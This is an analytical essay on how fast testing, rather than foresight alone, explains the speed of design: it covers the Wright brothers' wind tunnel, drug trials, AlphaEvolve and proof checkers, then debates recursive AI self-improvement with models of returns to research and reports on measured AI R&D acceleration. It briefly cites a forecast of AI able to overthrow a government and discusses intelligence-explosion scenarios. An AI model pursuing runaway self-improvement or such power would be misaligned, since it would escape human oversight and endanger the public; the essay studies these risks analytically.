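A programmer can find out in seconds whether a change to her code works, but a company that wants to know how a new concrete weathers may have to wait decades. On one view, such differences explain much of the variation in how fast people improve things. Designers are fast where tests are quick, cheap and faithful (meaning that a design that passes will also work in use), and slow elsewhere. Part of the gap between design and natural selection would then come from differences in testing rather than from foresight. Unlike Campbell's theory, this view doesn't require the designer's guesses to be blind.

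### A simple model of testing

The argument fits into one formula:

time per improvement = tests needed × time per test / tests run at once

Foresight reduces the number of tests, because a designer doesn't try designs she can predict will fail. Simulations and better instruments shorten each test. Extra laboratories or computers let people run more tests at once.

Yudkowsky's comparison can serve as an example. Suppose a mechanism evolves in a hundred steps, each taking a thousand generations of 25 years, in a population of a million, and each life counts as one test. Suppose also that a programmer writes her hundred parts in a four-hour afternoon and runs a test every two minutes, including typing time.

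| | Tests needed | Time per test | Tests at once | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 billion | 25 years | 1 million | 2.5 million years |
| Programmer | 120 | 2 minutes | 1 | 4 hours |

The programmer is about 5.5 billion times faster than the population. She needs about 830 million times fewer tests, and each test takes about 6.6 million times less time, but the population tests a million animals at once, which reduces her advantage by a factor of a million.

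If each of her tests took 25 years, she would need 3,000 years and would be only about 830 times faster than selection. If the animals had two-minute generations, selection would finish in 139 days. With these invented but plausible numbers, fast testing explains more of the difference in speed than foresight does, unless we also credit foresight with removing the need for a million simultaneous tests.

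The formula has limits. Running tests at the same time helps only if they don't depend on one another's results. Even if a designer's first choice is right, the total time can't be shorter than one test, unless she trusts her prediction enough to skip it. The formula also assumes that a design that passes the test will work in use. The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers passed its test but would have failed in another room.

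### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright thought that people had failed to fly partly because they got so little practice. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they estimated that the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, who died in a crash in 1896, spent about five hours in the air over five years.

The brothers planned to practise for hours at a time by flying a glider like a kite with one of them on board. But their 1900 glider needed stronger winds than they had calculated, and they glided for about two minutes in total that season. For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area and gave the wings the curve on which Lilienthal had based his published tables of air pressure. The new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. They first tried it on 27 July, made between 50 and 100 flights and left the test site on 20 August, according to the U.S.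 Centennial of Flight Commission. Each full-size glider therefore took them most of a year to plan, build and try, and after two seasons they still didn't know why their wings lifted so little.

That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long and sixteen inches square with a fan that blew air through it at about 25 miles an hour. They measured the lift and drag of miniature metal wings inside it, using balances they had designed. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* reports that they tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months. Testing that many by building one glider a year would have taken two centuries.

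Many of these were quick preliminary tests. For the detailed series, NASA counts about 30 models, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38, and the brothers recalled nearly 50. They wrote that they measured each model at every two and a half degrees from 0 to 45, which makes 19 angles per model and between 570 and 950 measurements in total. The series took about three weeks.

The tests showed that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. The main error was in a much older figure for air pressure, attributed to the engineer John Smeaton, which everyone used to calculate lift.

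The brothers changed one feature of their model wings at a time, so they learned how each feature affected lift and drag and could predict how other wings would behave. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Winging it?* reports that Wilbur told his friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, that they had never tested a surface exactly like the wings of their 1902 glider. The tunnel therefore shortened each test, and the predictions it made possible reduced the number of full-size gliders the brothers had to build.

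Cheap tests could still mislead the Wright brothers. When they flew the 1901 glider as a kite, twisting the wings seemed to turn it one way, but in free flight it turned the other way. The wing set at the steeper angle met more air resistance, slowed down and dropped. Their wind tunnel couldn't have revealed this either, because it held a small wing in place. They solved the problem with a movable rudder. The nearly 1,000 glides they made in September and October 1902 also confirmed the tunnel measurements.

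### Why new drugs take years

Drug researchers have made many of their laboratory methods far faster and cheaper. The first human genome sequence took more than ten years and cost $3 billion, but according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, later machines could sequence one in a few days for $1,000. But *When Quality Beats Quantity* reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the total decline at about 80-fold.

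One common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. *When Quality Beats Quantity* objects that this risks being circular, because people judge how easy a drug was to find by how much the research cost. It argues that companies have instead run short of faithful tests. Once a good test for a disease has led to good drugs, researchers move on to diseases with worse tests.

A small calculation shows how much faithfulness matters. Suppose a company tests n compounds in the laboratory and picks the one with the best score. If r is the correlation between laboratory scores and results in patients, then

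expected benefit of the chosen compound = r × expected best score among n compounds

with both measured in standard deviations above the average. For 1,000 compounds with normally distributed scores, the best is about 3.24 standard deviations above average, and for 10,000 it is about 3.85. With r at 0.5, testing 10,000 compounds gives an expected benefit of 1.93. With r at 0.6, testing only 1,000 gives 1.94. A slightly more faithful test is therefore worth as much as ten times as many tests.

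The decline in drugs per dollar doesn't measure speed directly, and other causes probably contributed, including stricter safety rules and the difficulty of improving on existing drugs. But a single case clearly shows how much time trials in people need.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to design the molecule and to choose the protein it blocks, which the company identified at the end of 2019. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that its record for going from nothing to a candidate drug is 9 to 18 months. After that, he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

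In an early trial, 71 patients at 22 centres received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The company expects approval to take about four more years even if all goes well.

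The company plans to enrol 320 patients by November 2028, treat each for 52 weeks, report results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. All of this provides one test of one drug. The trial needs many patients because lungs deteriorate at different speeds in different people, so a few patients couldn't show whether the drug works, just as a few lives can't show a 3% advantage in number of offspring.

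If the timetable holds, nearly eleven years will have passed between choosing the protein and approval. Even if designing the molecule took 18 months, designing it in a day would shorten the total by only about a seventh. Better predictions could help more by preventing failures. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, so a company that could predict which ones would work might run a tenth as many trials. That would save a great deal of money, but each successful drug would still take years to test.

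### Search with a language model and a scoring program

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), combines selection with informed guesses in a field where tests take little effort. A person provides a starting program and a second program that scores any version of it. The system repeatedly takes an earlier version from a database and shows it to a language model, along with other versions and their scores. The model suggests an edit, and the system applies it, runs and scores the new program, and adds it to the database if it is promising. The system can test each version on easy cases first so that it wastes little time on bad ones.

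This resembles natural selection, except that the language model's edits are not random. In one example, the model improves an image-recognition program by adding ", weight_decay=1e-4", a standard setting that helps such programs cope with new images. Typing 19 characters at random would mean choosing among more than 10^37 strings. That comparison is unfair to older evolutionary programs, which used mutations that people had written, such as swapping one operation for another, but these are hard to design well.

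Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. The improved search program that produced such results came from 15 successive mutations.

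Some tests used simulations. The system searched for a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers by trying rules on a simulator built from records of past work. Google then used the winning rule in its data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have gone unused. Measurements after the change agreed with the simulator's results.

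AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of suggestions from its language models, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models, used millions. Each FunSearch test could take at most 20 minutes on one processor, but an AlphaEvolve test could use about 100 hours of computing. A million tests at 20 minutes each take about 330,000 hours, enough for 3,300 tests at 100 hours each. Better suggestions therefore made it practical to run tests that took much more computing. The systems differed in other ways too, so the models may not account for all of the roughly thousandfold reduction in suggestions.

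Counting tests is also harder than it looks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for an answer, rather than the answer itself. In the work by Novikov and colleagues, such a program might get 1,000 seconds to improve on the best answer so far. One evaluation of a search program can therefore include a huge number of quick trials that don't use a language model.

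Novikov and colleagues removed components one at a time to find out which mattered. They tested each version on two tasks, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central one, and averaged three runs. The results were worse when the language model always received the original program, which prevented improvements from building on one another. On matrix multiplication, they were also worse when the system used only a small language model. So both selection and the quality of the suggestions contributed.

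But all of these versions used a language model. The small-model version comes closest to isolating the value of informed suggestions, though it shows only how much a better model improves on one that already makes good suggestions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares similar systems more fairly, under equal budgets, but it doesn't replace the language model with random edits either.

Newer systems have kept the same basic loop. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses it to fill a grid with as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns, and a computer can check each grid exactly. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to improve code that calculates with encrypted data, keeping only high-scoring versions that also give correct answers. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the language models also design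 and run experiments, so they help choose the tests as well as the candidates.

All these projects depend on a good scoring program. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) notes that many scientific problems are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. Many other problems are harder to evaluate. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need experiments done by hand, which rules out much of the work on a drug like rentosertib.

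### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is perhaps the most accurate quick test of all. It is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but nobody has to read thousands of failed attempts. Many searchers can therefore work at once without overwhelming the people who judge the results.

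On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. This solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for one agent working without a break. A single agent might have needed more or less time, since some of the 10,000 probably duplicated one another's work and others may have shared useful results.

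The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already narrowed the search before the agents began, so the 88 hours leave out part of the effort.

A proof checker is little use without good suggestions to check. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^100 possible proofs, and a computer that checked a billion every second would never get through them. Proof checkers have existed for about half a century, and the Navier–Stokes problem stayed open for most of that time. Fast checking was therefore not enough, and the recent progress must have come largely from better suggestions and the computing power to produce many of them.

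### When theory replaces tests

Defenders of foresight can reply that a good theory makes many tests unnecessary. The Wrights' propellers are a strong example. The brothers couldn't afford a long series of experiments, and shipbuilders had only rules of thumb for propellers. After months of argument, the brothers worked out their own theory, treating a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral. Their first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work. That was about a third more than Hiram Maxim or Samuel Langley had achieved, although Maxim had spent $100,000 on his attempts to fly.

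Sometimes trial and error is too dangerous, as it was for the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Adding bricks to the pile of uranium and graphite to see what happened could have been disastrous. Yudkowsky describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi instead calculated that the pile would sustain a reaction somewhere between its 56th and 57th layers. His team added the 57th layer with neutron-absorbing rods in place, then pulled one out in stages, and the reaction began to sustain itself when he said it would.

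Both theories drew on earlier tests. The propeller calculations used the wind-tunnel measurements, and Fermi's team had built about thirty smaller piles to study how neutrons behaved. Theory made it possible to apply those results to designs nobody had tried. Drug researchers have no theory of the human body that predicts a drug's effects nearly as reliably. It is uncertain whether a much better thinker could build one from existing data.

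A system like AlphaEvolve could help separate the effects of foresight and testing. Researchers could run it with a strong language model, a weak one, and random edits from a hand-written list, keeping the starting and scoring programs the same. They would count how many tests each version needed to reach a given score. They could then slow the scoring program, or limit how many tests ran at once, and measure the total time.

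The difference in the number of tests would measure how much informed suggestions help, and the change in total time would measure how much fast testing helps. If random edits never reached the target, researchers could estimate only the minimum benefit of the suggestions.

Even this experiment wouldn't isolate foresight completely, because language models learn from text in which people recorded the results of many earlier tests. Part of the strong model's advantage would come from that knowledge. Researchers could reduce this problem by inventing puzzles whose rules appear in no existing text, though the model would still use general methods of reasoning it had learned from people.

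## What the comparison implies for AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky never set out his inference from natural selection to AI as a list, but his 2008 posts and 2013 report support this reconstruction:

1. Natural selection slowly built human brains.
2. Those brains then improved tools, crops and machines far faster than selection improves organisms.
3. People did this without redesigning their own brains.
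4. An AI that is good enough at AI research could redesign itself or build a better successor.
5. A better designer makes the next improvement sooner.
6. AI might therefore start to improve much faster than people have ever improved anything.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, illustrates how a better designer speeds up progress. The engineers' brains have run at the same speed throughout. If the engineers were instead programs running on the chips they design, and each doubling took two years of their own working time, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky has used versions of this example since the 1990s, and he argues in the 2013 report that Moore's law would hardly stay on its old schedule if the engineers thought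 a million times faster.

The four years are not a forecast, because fast-thinking engineers would still have to wait for factories, and each doubling has needed more work than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

### What "Surprised by Brains" can establish

Yudkowsky wrote *Surprised by Brains* to counter the feeling that such a jump is too absurd to consider. It is a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic who have watched the whole history of the universe but never seen an intelligence. The believer suggests that brains might beat natural selection by three orders of magnitude, which is close to Vinge's figure. His boldest guess is that a billion years later, brains might need as little as a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts. The sceptic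 finds this ridiculous, but the guess turned out to be far too cautious. When the sceptic demands one reason for such speed, the believer says "abstraction", meaning that a brain can test a few designs and learn something about many it hasn't tested.

Somebody reasoning only from the past record would not have predicted the arrival of humans. But Yudkowsky could have written the same dialogue about a breakthrough that never came. One reader commented that the dialogue shows a jump is possible but not that one is probable. Yudkowsky largely agreed, replying that the arrival of AI won't be like the arrival of human intelligence and that he chooses his analogies using knowledge that isn't in them. Any argument that another jump is likely therefore has to rest on facts about AI.

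### Hanson on innovations that spread

Robin Hanson accepts that growth can speed up abruptly. He has estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every thousand years or so among farmers, and every fifteen years since industrialization. He thinks another such change could cut the doubling time to weeks. But he disagrees that one AI would get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself, because he thinks growth comes from many small innovations that people share across an economy.

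Hanson explained in the comments on the dialogue that humans left chimpanzees so far behind because genes for a better brain couldn't cross into another species. Ideas do spread between people, which has limited how far ahead any inventor gets. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from soon reaching the others.

Yudkowsky answered that the important gains would come from rewriting the mind itself. People can't install a better cortex the way they can buy a better computer mouse. This is a good reason to think that people couldn't keep up by copying an AI's improvements, but a much weaker reason to think that other AIs couldn't. Yudkowsky thought AIs were unlikely to trade improvements with each other, but he didn't explain why in that exchange. Today's leading language models are similar enough that a training method invented at one company often works at another.

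Hanson's argument implies a limit on how far one AI can get ahead, but not on how fast all AIs together can improve. Even if he is right about sharing, Yudkowsky could still be right about speed, because every AI company could accelerate at once.

### Christiano on what selection rewarded

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, raised a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Humans became vastly better at technology than chimpanzees after a few million years and fairly small changes to the brain. Christiano points out that selection on our ape ancestors favored abilities like finding food and mates, and barely favored doing science or accumulating culture. A small change that would have made them much better at technology could therefore go millions of years without evolving.

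AI companies test their models on useful work and earn money when the models improve, so if a small change would make a model much more useful, they will probably find it early, and a mediocre version will come before an excellent one. Christiano expected progress without a sudden leap, though it could still be very fast.

One answer is that AI developers don't fully aim at useful abilities either. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making most language models, a model learns only to predict text, and other abilities emerge as a by-product. OpenAI published its models' prediction scores in November 2026, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The 2013 report also argues that once selection favoured intelligence in our ancestors, each further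 gain doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more effort.

The first answer is weaker now that companies also train models directly on programming and research tasks. An ability nobody predicted can still develop gradually.

Christiano objects to using evolution as a precedent, but he doesn't think AI will develop slowly. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless developers slow down.

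### Pope on learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the jump in human abilities had a cause that doesn't apply to AI. Before culture, nearly everything a brain learned was lost at death. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, while selection updates the genome once. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

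On this account, brains had been learning quickly for hundreds of millions of years, and humans took off when they began passing on what they learned to later generations. A jump of that size requires a fast process whose results were being lost. AI development has no such loss to fix, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Evolution produced billions of short-lived learners, and what each one learned was lost when it died. Pope concludes that if we understand why humans took off, and the cause is absent in AI, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI at all.

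AI also loses some of what it learns, but it keeps far more than a billionth. An agent that works something out during a task may lose it when the task ends, unless it saves notes or its developers train on the record.

Yudkowsky's supporters can draw a stronger argument from Pope's concessions. Pope says AI progress might still take off quickly if AIs do AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities, though he expects both to be less abrupt than human culture was. He also notes that people could never change the architecture of their own brains, so the feedback loop in AI research would be new. Yudkowsky's argument depends on that loop, regardless of what caused the jump in human abilities.

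Pope's argument is a stronger objection to the ratio. If people gained a factor of 100,000 by preserving knowledge that used to be lost when they died, we can't use that factor to estimate how much an AI would gain by redesigning itself.

### A model of returns to research

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists often describe this with r, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AIs do the research, effort per month rises in proportion to their capability.

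To double capability again, the researchers then need 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last doubling took, but they work twice as fast. So

time for each doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the one before

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each is slower. Small differences add up over ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand. Here the first doubling takes four months:

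| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.1 years |

Computer chips have a high r by this measure. Their density grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, which gives an r of roughly 5. If their engineers had been software running on the chips, each doubling of density would have taken 0.57 times as long as the last, provided nothing else slowed them down.

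We can't infer r from the fact that design is a thousand times faster than selection, because that ratio compares two processes and r describes how a single process changes as it uses up its easier ideas. A machine could design a thousand times faster than people at first and still slow down with every doubling.

### Estimates of r

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, put their central estimate of r for software at 1.2. Their plausible range ran from 0.4 to 3.6, which is consistent with both an explosion and a stall. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, had earlier estimated about 0.8 for Stockfish, an unusually well-documented chess program, and more than 1 for some other kinds of software.

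Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains one way this can overstate r. Some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so they look better after their discovery as companies enlarge their runs. During a fast software-driven takeoff, computing power would stay roughly constant, so this extra gain would disappear.

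Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. Suppose matching a company's 2026 model with its 2025 methods would have taken about three times as much computing power. If the company tried its 2026 methods at the scale it used in 2025, it might find that they cut the computing power needed by a factor of only 2.5. Davidson considers a correction like this small, but it matters because the central estimate of r is so close to the threshold. The logarithm of 2.5 is 83% of the logarithm of 3, so the correction would lower an r of 1.2 to 1.0.

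The source of past gains also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. AIs can filter and write training text, but some useful data has to come from the world. Training these small models took about a millionth of the computing power of the training runs in Davidson's example, so the balance between data and model gains may differ at the largest scale.

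### Computing power and experiments

The simple model leaves out something AI researchers need as much as ideas, which is computing power to test them. As with Edison's filaments, good guesses still have to wait for trials. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

research effort = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power is fixed, quadrupling the labour only doubles the effort. An r of 1.2 is then too low for an explosion, because each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. Doublings get shorter only if r exceeds 2. Some estimates of r already try to allow for the limit on computing power, so two people who both say "1.2" may mean different things.

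Nobody knows how well labour can replace experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to data from four AI companies. In the first, researchers and computing power could easily substitute for each other. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding more of one helped little without more of the other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion.

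### Evidence from Anthropic

In late 2026, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, gave outsiders their first detailed look at how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test scores, computing records, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

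Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Suppose better methods normally supply two-thirds of progress and more computing power supplies the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double total progress. Cotra puts that figure at two to three. If researchers' output and experiments matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times to account for ideas becoming harder to find.

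Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which fits. But people judge their own speed-ups badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers using AI tools much weaker than today's believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

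The report still changed forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret it as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They now expect that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 to replace all of a company's human researchers. They reach similar dates by several methods, but many of these rely on the same data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

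### Whether AI caused the acceleration

AI progress had sped up once before, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many tests began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Around then, companies started using much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train models that reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no acceleration on one of its four measures, a programming test with only five attempts and no outside tools.

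The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company may therefore have had one speed-up from the same kind of training, with Anthropic's coming later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025, but thinks AI assistance explains most of the acceleration now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

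If nostalgebraist is right, the episode supports Hanson. An important innovation reached a rival in about a year and a half, and that rival then caught up.

### The fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 25% has a loss of 1.39.

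*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR. They cover 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that the models gave to the right piece of text therefore rose by about 2% a year until February 2026 and has risen by about 17% a year since.

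gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary explanation than research done by AI. OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research almost at once, with more computing power. This fits the slow progress before 2026, when GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same scores plotted against computing power, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs.

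The measurement also has problems. OpenAI has acknowledged that it used a small amount of code, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the scores because he wants companies to agree not to go below a given loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what makes them useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against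 a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could find better training methods while they waited. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. In their extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z.

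These objections mostly concern loss as a limit, and the fall in loss is still real. But they show why loss can't measure the whole effect of AI on AI research. If AI helped mainly with reinforcement learning, progress could double while loss stayed flat.

### What would settle the dispute

The rival explanations predict different things for 2027. If AI research is compounding, Anthropic's models should improve faster still, even if its computing power grows no faster than before. If the company has only had a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, progress should continue at about the present rate. And if OpenAI has been working through a backlog of human ideas, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. We can't infer from a doubled pace alone whether r is above or below 1, because adding a lot of AI labour would speed up research for a while in either case.

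Companies could find out sooner by giving similar research teams the same computing budget and problems, but letting some use the newest models and others use models a year old. Repeating this with different budgets would show how far AI labour can make up for fewer experiments. Companies could also run each year's new methods at the previous year's scale, as Davidson recommends, and publish the results alongside the growth in their research inputs. That would give a better estimate of r than chess programs can.

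Until then, informed people can disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs better than any human expert at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Knowing exactly how much faster Davy's design work was than the moth's evolution would not bring either of them much closer to an answer.
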